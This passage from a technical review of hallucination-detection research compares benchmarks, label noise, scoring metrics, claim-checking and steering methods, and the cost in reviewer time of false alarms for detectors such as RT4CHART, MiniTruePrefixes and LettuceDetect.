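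The annotators also found the debatable classes hard to apply. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.75 when they separated consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. Ding and colleagues, who reused FaithBench's documents, call the two debatable classes vague and link several annotation errors to them. Ding and colleagues' out-dependent class requires annotators to cite a web page that supplies the missing knowledge, which makes the label easier to check.

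### Label noise and long sources

FaithBench's passages are mostly under 400 words. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+ and found that labelling gets harder with longer sources. The sources for its 3,224 answers average 9,300 characters, with a maximum of 94,000. The average is about seven times that for RAGTruth's question answering.

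After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed, so about one in nine agreed labels was still wrong. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence and dropped the least reliable annotators partway through.

They then tested the effect of mistakes in the labels, known as label noise. In one version, a language model wrote the labels. In the others, the researchers changed 15% of the human labels, either by substituting labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final verdict or by flipping labels at random. The table shows the apparent F1 on each set of test labels for three detectors: a prompted LLM judge, the same judge with three worked examples in its prompt, and a version of Mistral-7B trained on clean labels.

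| Test labels | Judge | Judge with examples | Trained Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Written by a language model | – | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Selected annotators' dissenting labels | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting labels drawn at random | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Flipped at random | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The 0.929 figure shows how misleading model-written labels can be. The labels appear to come from the plain judge, which agreed with the human labels only 74.9% of the time. The detector was the same judge with three examples added to its prompt. It made many of the same mistakes, which counted as correct because they matched the labels.

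Human labeling mistakes lowered the detectors' scores less than random ones did. Chen and colleagues suggest that people make mistakes on hard cases, which detectors often get wrong too, so the errors partly offset each other. Similar scores on two sets of labels therefore do not prove that the labels are equally good.

Noise in the training labels did less damage, lowering Mistral-7B's F1 on clean test labels from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. But the changed labels in this experiment could be wrong in either direction, whereas the mistakes in RAGTruth's labels are mostly omissions. Labels that consistently omit the same kinds of error seem more likely to train a detector to accept them. Yu and colleagues relabelled only RAGTruth's test outputs, so the number of unmarked errors in the training texts, which LettuceDetect's developers used, is unknown.

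All the detectors did worse on long sources. The plain judge's F1 fell from 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000, and Mistral-7B's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Some of this drop may come from labeling errors, since annotators probably also make more mistakes on long sources. The share of hallucinated answers may also vary with length, which would affect F1.

TRIVIA+ may contain relatively few subtle errors. To find likely hallucinations efficiently, Chen and colleagues chose questions for which one model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. An answer with one wrong date would usually share too much wording to qualify. But the researchers found that detectors performed about equally well at different levels of overlap, which suggests the filter did not make the benchmark much easier.

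Some benchmarks for questions without a source have no human labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* describes a common shortcut, in which researchers label an answer as hallucinated if its word overlap with a short reference answer falls below a cut-off, which is 0.3 in some studies and 0.5 in others. These labels can be wrong in the opposite direction from RAGTruth's, because a correct answer that adds a true detail may count as a hallucination. The paper compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when researchers prompted the judge to decide whether the answer was correct rather than whether the reference supported it.

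### A shortcut in RAGTruth

A detector can also score well on RAGTruth by guessing from the type of task, without detecting hallucinations. The dataset's three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and writing a text from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, annotators marked hallucinations in 86% of the texts written from data, but in only 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a rule that flags all texts written from data and no others. The paper compared the rule with two detectors that use a model's internal states, SAPLMA, which probes hidden states, and ReDeEP, which estimates how much the model relies on the source and how much on its own memory.

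| Method | AUROC on all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Flag every text written from data | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| ReDeEP, scoring single tokens | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scoring longer chunks | 0.746 |

The token version of ReDeEP did much worse within a single task, where the shortcut is useless. Its AUROC was 0.636 for answers, 0.577 for summaries and, for texts written from data, 0.395, which is worse than guessing. The prompts for that last task contain JSON data, and a simple probe of the model's internal states could identify them perfectly. The information is therefore available, but this doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses the format as a cue.

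The detectors also failed on new data. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, all the methods that Dubanowska and colleagues tried scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. They blame the problem on researchers combining RAGTruth's tasks into one score, not on RAGTruth itself, whose creators reported results for each task separately.

Missing labels may have made it easier for detectors to score well by recognising the task. RAGTruth++ covers only answers and summaries, and its annotators found ten times as many errors as the original annotators did. With complete labels, the hallucination rates for these tasks would be closer to the rate for texts written from data, so recognising the task would help detectors less.

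### Why scores from different benchmarks don't compare

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, not the detector alone. They write the score of detector *d* on benchmark *B* as

*S*(*d*; *B*) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

Here ℓ is the benchmark's label for a text, ℓ̂ is the detector's output converted into the same form, μ is the scoring rule, and E is the average over the benchmark's texts. Each of these can change while the detector stays the same. The conversion alone may involve choosing a threshold, splitting an answer into claims, or combining verdicts on several sentences into one.

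Detection scores can depend heavily on where the errors come from. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B separately for several benchmarks. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, for which a language model wrote wrong answers on request, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's question answering and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors are natural.

Even with the same texts and errors, the scoring rule for spans can reverse a comparison. Suppose the annotators mark "21 March" as the error in a summary of the ship's notice. Here are the scores of three possible predictions under three rules:

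| Predicted span | Exact match | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21 March" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "21" | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| "On 21 March" | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |

Belikova and Rykov propose a metric called Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a marked span, and its recall is the share of marked spans that contain a predicted span. If the marked span is "21 March" and the number is wrong, a prediction of "21" gets full credit, but "On 21 March" gets none because it includes one extra word. Character F1 scores "On 21 March" higher than "21".

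To see how much this matters in practice, Belikova and Rykov took 154 English answers that several people had annotated and treated one person's marks as a detector's prediction. They scored those marks against either the characters that most of the other annotators had marked or all the characters that any of them had marked.

| Scoring rule | Marked by most | Marked by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
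| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 against the majority's marks would therefore match the average annotator on this data, although its score would look mediocre. The wider reference lowers the two older measures and raises the new one, because a larger area is more likely to contain all of a person's marks.

Span Coverage F1 is also easy to exploit. A prediction that includes only one character from each marked span gets a perfect score, even though it would cover only 3.1% of the marked text in this data. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap such as character F1.

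## Methods that catch more subtle errors, and their cost

Developers can catch more of the errors that detectors miss by training a detector on subtle errors written for that purpose, checking each claim separately, using a detector to steer a model while it writes, or asking a judge about specific kinds of error. These are the four main methods, and they usually take more computing time, raise more false alarms, or both. Few of the studies report which kinds of error their method catches.

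### Training on generated errors

The four prompts that Harary and colleagues used to produce subtle errors also put tags around each one. The tags let the researchers label every fragment of a summary automatically. A fragment that stops before the planted error is faithful, and one that includes it is not. Here is the detector's F1 for unfaithful text after each stage of training:

| Training data | SummEditsPrefixes | RAGTruthPrefixes |
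|---|---|---|
| Complete texts only (MiniTrue) | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| Plus fragments with errors that GPT-4 located in existing summaries | 77.5 | 44.7 |
| Plus fragments with generated subtle errors (MiniTruePrefixes) | 78.1 | 47.6 |

Training on the generated errors added 0.6 points on the first test set, within the margin of error, and 2.9 on the second. Most of the improvement came from the earlier training on fragments. Harary and colleagues did not report results by kind of error, so the extra points may not come from the kinds they targeted. They also did not test whether the same amount of ordinary training data would have helped as much. The method is cheap, though, because developers pay for the generated examples once and the detector runs no slower afterwards.

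*HalluPeer* provides better evidence that detectors can learn from planted errors. A detector trained only on errors planted in peer reviews found all 20 real errors in a separate set of 1,161 reviews, though with so few cases its true recall could be as low as about 83%. Its F1 barely changed when other language models planted the errors, so it had not just learned patterns specific to one model's errors. But it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without an error, or roughly 250, about 12 false alarms for every real error.

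*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) argues that a fixed generator's errors gradually become too easy for the detector, and proposes a generator that evolves with the detector. Xu and colleagues mention two other limits of their training data: each example contains a single error, whereas real outputs often contain several, and generated errors are less varied than natural ones.

The largest recent effort is a new version of LettuceDetect, based on a language model with two billion parameters. To train it, Kovács, He and colleagues (*Beyond Document Grounding*, 2026) started with correct answers about code, the output of software tools, scientific papers, software documentation and Wikipedia articles. A language model proposed one or two small replacements in each answer they wanted to corrupt, and a program made the changes and recorded their exact positions. The program rejected edits that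 covered too much of the answer or contained giveaway words such as "incorrect". About half of the attempted edits to code failed these checks.

The new detector reached a span F1 of 0.82 on Wikipedia answers and 0.87 on software documentation, where the test errors came from the same process as the training errors. It reached only 0.57 on RAGTruth's natural errors, even though it was also trained on RAGTruth examples. Unmarked errors in RAGTruth probably account for part of the gap. Its F1 for whole outputs on RAGTruth was 0.818, compared with 0.792 for the older LettuceDetect.

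### Checking each claim against parts of the source

Yu and colleagues call their claim-by-claim checker RT4CHART. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time, without seeing the source.
2. The model compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the source and labels it supported, contradicted or absent for each chunk.
3. A program combines the labels. One contradiction makes the claim contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting chunk makes it supported, and if there is none, it is absent.
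4. The model checks each claim again against the whole source. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points the model to that chunk. If not, the model searches from scratch.
5. The program flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or absent after the second check.

In the free-trial example, the source has four sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
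2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

With chunks of two sentences that overlap by one, the five claims in the answer get these labels:

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Chunks combined | Whole source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
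| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Absent | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The claim about the extension depends on sentence 1 for the plan, sentence 2 for who is eligible and sentence 4 for the length. No chunk contains all three, so checking the claim against any single chunk gives the wrong label, and checking it against the whole source corrects the label. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used chunks of 25 sentences that overlapped by 10.

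On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART reached an F1 of 0.776, while the best of the four existing detectors they tested reached 0.424. Most of this improvement came from using a general-purpose language model as the judge:

| Method on RAGTruth++ | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with one prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RT4CHART without the second check | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
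| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 instead of GPT-4o mini | 0.808 | 0.983 | 0.887 |

Splitting the answer and checking chunks raised F1 by only 0.013 over a single prompt, about as much as RT4CHART's score varied between runs. The second check added 0.036. The extra steps helped much more with identifying which words were wrong, raising span F1 from 0.08 to 0.40.

GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, missed almost nothing on RAGTruth++ and lost little precision. The trade-off was much worse on RAGTruth-Enhance:

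| Model in RT4CHART, on RAGTruth-Enhance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.795 |

About 1,580 of the 2,675 outputs in this dataset contain a hallucination, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.74, not far below the 0.795 that RT4CHART scored with GLM-4.7. RT4CHART's scores also imply that it flagged about 800 of the roughly 1,090 outputs labelled faithful, or nearly three quarters, with GLM-4.7 and about 410 with GPT-4o mini. Some of these may contain errors that weren't marked in the dataset, but Yu and colleagues also report that RT4CHART flags faithful answers when the retrieved documents repeat themselves, conflict with each other or differ slightly in wording.

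RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini correctly labeled only 40.9% of the contradiction cases, compared with 27.5% for a single prompt. It probably flagged many of the others as absent, given its overall recall of 92%. The label still matters because the checker gives the reviewer the source text that refutes a claim only for claims it labels as contradicted. If it labels a wrong date as absent, the reviewer has to find the right date.

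RT4CHART needs many calls to a language model. In the free-trial example, it makes one call to split the answer, then 15 to compare the parts with chunks and five to compare them with the whole source. Using RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini to check all of RAGTruth-Enhance cost $27.93, about one cent per output. Liu and colleagues paid $10.97 to have GPT-6 Sol judge the same number of RAGTruth outputs with one call each. A single call to a newer, much stronger model can therefore cost less than many calls to a weak one. The two studies used different labels, so they don't show which method is more accurate.

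### Steering a model as it writes

A detector that can judge unfinished text can also prevent errors. Harary and colleagues had MiniTruePrefixes check each word, or part of a word, that a language model was considering. For each candidate, it estimates the probability *p* that the source supports the summary up to and including that word. If *p* is below 0.5, the method adjusts the candidate's score ℓ:

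ℓ ← ℓ + 5 × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This multiplies the word's probability by (*p* / (1 − *p*))⁵, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model summarising the ship's notice has written "On" and gives "21" a probability of 60% and "12" a probability of 40%. If the detector gives "On 21" a *p* of 0.2, the probability of "21" shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 before rescaling, and the model will almost certainly write "12". If *p* is 0.4, it shrinks by a factor of about eight, which still makes "12" more likely than "21". If the detector wrongly gives "On 21" a *p* of 0.6, the probabilities don't change.

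The researchers tested this on 2,500 articles from XSum and 2,500 from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of summary sentences that a large version of MiniCheck accepted, and also had GPT-4.1 rate some of the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Size of summarising model | Articles | MiniCheck score | GPT-4.1 rating | Time per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
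| 1 billion parameters | XSum | 66.7 → 74.8 | 2.53 → 3.13 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 billion | CNN/DM | 71.7 → 79.2 | 3.23 → 3.41 | 2.9 times |
| 3 billion | XSum | 76.2 → 82.4 | 3.34 → 3.59 | 1.8 times |
| 3 billion | CNN/DM | 80.1 → 85.8 | 3.68 → 3.73 | 1.6 times |
| 8 billion | XSum | 81.5 → 87.0 | 3.63 → 3.84 | 1.4 times |
| 8 billion | CNN/DM | 87.9 → 90.8 | 3.87 → 3.90 | 1.4 times |

The smallest model gained the most from steering. It also slowed down the most, because the detector is as large as the model itself. On XSum, the 3-billion-parameter model with steering scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter model without it, at about the same speed and with half the memory. On CNN/DM, it still scored below the larger model.

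Measuring the gain with MiniCheck is partly circular because MiniCheck is the same general type of detector as the one doing the steering. A smaller version of MiniCheck missed the "US Army veteran" error. If both detectors miss an error, steering won't prevent it and the score won't fall because of it. If steering replaced ten obvious errors with ten subtle ones that MiniCheck misses, the score would rise even though the summaries contained just as many errors.

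Harary and colleagues also used MiniCheck scores to choose the cut-off of 0.5. The highest scores in that test came from a version that also boosted words the detector scored highly, but the researchers rejected it because its summaries were visibly worse. Evaluation with GPT-4.1, a more independent check, showed no clear improvement for the largest model on CNN/DM. No human annotators rated the summaries.

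One of the paper's own examples of a successful correction illustrates the problem. The source article says that Pidgeley, a footballer who "had been playing" for Leatherhead, has made 260 appearances for nine clubs and could make his "Rovers debut" in Forest Green's next match. The original summary says he has played 260 league games and plays for Forest Green. Harary and colleagues count the Forest Green claim as a hallucination, but it is a reasonable inference from his coming debut. The steered summary calls him a Leatherhead player with "over 260 league appearances". Steering removed the Forest Green claim, but it kept "league" and added "over", neither of which is in the article.

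A poor detector can also do harm. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model with MiniTrue instead lowered its XSum score from 81.5 to 79.7. The method also needs the model's scores for each candidate word, so it doesn't work with closed models whose providers keep those scores private.

### Asking about specific errors

A judge asked a general question about faithfulness might not count a missing "may" as an error, but a checklist can include a specific question about it. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for checking summaries, six under each of five headings. The questions include whether the summary omits words such as "may", exaggerates the scope of a finding, or gives different figures from the source. A judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, and a program averages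 the scores under each heading. A small neural network, trained on human-labelled English texts, turns the five averages into a verdict.

The wording of the questions still matters. One covers causes that are "not stated, implied, or supported" by the source. The claim that the buffet made 100 people ill could pass, because the ship's notice implies it. Averaging can hide a problem here too. If a missing "may" gets a 1 on one question and the other five questions get 10s, the heading's average is 8.5. Several of the questions overlap, which should help because a missing "may" should then lower more than one score.

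The researchers tested the checklists on answers in four languages and summaries in eight, none of them English. The table shows average balanced accuracy:

| Judge | Text | Plain prompt | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Summaries | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answers | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Summaries | 74.5 | 74.8 |

The checklist helped Qwen by about five points but made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which was already better with a plain prompt. Some of Qwen's gain, and nearly all of it for answers, came from training on human labels. When the researchers replaced the trained network with Qwen itself, the scores were 77.2 for answers and 74.3 for summaries. The study gives no results by kind of error, so it doesn't show whether the questions about certainty and scope caught errors of those kinds.

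The checklist takes five calls per text instead of one. Putting all the questions into a single call reduced Qwen's accuracy on answers by just over one point, from 81.5 to 80.2.

Liu and colleagues gave judges a definition of one broad type of error at a time, such as a false fact, a logical contradiction or a conflict with the source. Their faithfulness question covers everything the source contradicts or doesn't support, so it still combines all the kinds of subtle hallucination. They also told judges to accept reasonable inferences and abstractions, which could let through inferred claims and generalisations. They did not compare these questions with a general one, so it is unclear whether asking about one type at a time helps.

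The table below adds costs and a fourth judge, GPT-6 Luna, to their results on the 77 RAGTruth outputs with only subtle errors:

| Judge | Outputs with only subtle errors: flagged | Outputs with no marked error: flagged | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 42% | 3% | $0.03 |
| jev | 55% | 14% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 29% | $4.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 70% | $0.16 |

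The judges that caught more subtle errors also raised more false alarms. GPT-6 Luna caught nearly all the subtle errors, but flagging 70% of outputs at random would catch about 70% of them. GPT-6 Sol was the best at telling subtle errors from clean text, with a gap of 49 points between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. It was also by far the most expensive judge.

Another option is to combine cheap judges. Liu and colleagues had jev judge the 20% of outputs on which Perplexity Decider was least confident, which raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6% at about 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the 20% share using the same data they tested on, but balanced accuracy was still 84.2% when they chose the share using separate data. This method can't catch errors that the first judge confidently accepts. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first judge because, across the five types of error, it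 was at least 90% confident in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

The new LettuceDetect marks each wrong span and labels it a contradiction, a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition. It also assigns one of 13 subcategories, such as "temporal" for a wrong date or "numerical" for a wrong count, which are defined in the model card for *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*. No subcategory covers a missing "may" or a claim that is too broad, so these errors would have to go under a general subcategory such as "claim" or "elaboration".

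The detector's span F1 across the whole test set was 0.689, dropping to 0.585 when the category also had to be right and to 0.468 when the subcategory did. So about 85% of the text it correctly marked had the right category, and 68% had the right subcategory. Subcategories are hard to assign partly because they overlap. The model card shows two outputs for the same unsupported statement that a city's population is 2 million, one labelled "numerical" and the other "claim".

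KR Labs' *lettucedect-v2-taxonomy-head* is a cheaper alternative that uses one small model to find the spans and another to label them. Given the correct spans, the second model chose the right category 82% of the time and the right subcategory 64% of the time. When the first model had to find the spans, typed F1 was only 0.461 for categories and 0.315 for subcategories. Kovács and colleagues do not report the recall of either version for each type of error. The labels could help a reviewer sort flags, but there is no evidence yet that they help the detector catch more subtle errors.

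The new version of LettuceDetect improves most clearly on code. It reached a span F1 of 0.60 in the code test, compared with 0.17 for the old version. Older detectors tend to flag correct new code because it doesn't appear in the source, and MiniCheck flagged all 2,015 answers in the test.

### What false alarms cost reviewers

Someone has to check each flagged output, which can cost far more than running the detector. Liu and colleagues' results for RAGTruth show how quickly this work grows. The lower half of the table applies the same error rates to 1,000 outputs of which only 5% contain a hallucination, a rate that might be typical of a good current model.

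| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| **RAGTruth, 2,675 outputs** | | |
| Hallucinated outputs flagged (of 943) | 887 | 646 |
| Other outputs flagged (of 1,732) | 499 | 55 |
| Total to review | 1,386 | 701 |
| **1,000 outputs, 5% hallucinated** | | |
| Hallucinated outputs flagged | 47 | 34 |
| Other outputs flagged | 274 | 30 |
| Total to review | 321 | 64 |

On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol catches 241 more hallucinated outputs than Perplexity Decider but requires 685 more reviews. If each review takes five minutes, that is about 14 minutes of review time for each additional hallucinated output caught. When only 5% of outputs are hallucinated, it catches 13 more and requires 257 more reviews. That is 21 hours of work, or more than an hour and a half for each additional hallucinated output caught. A hospital might accept that much review time for discharge summaries, but few companies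 would accept it for routine customer emails.

Unmarked errors in RAGTruth probably inflate these false alarm rates. But even if GPT-6 Sol's true rate were half as high, reviewers would find nothing wrong in about three quarters of the flagged outputs in the 5% case. Reviewers who rarely find an error may start to skim, which makes subtle errors easy to miss.

Highlighting suspect words can speed up review if the highlights are accurate. On RAGTruth-Enhance, only 40% of the text that RT4CHART marked was hallucinated, probably because it often marks whole sentences. The figure for the older LettuceDetect was 73%, but it marked only 29% of the hallucinated text, so a reviewer who read only its highlights would miss most of the errors.
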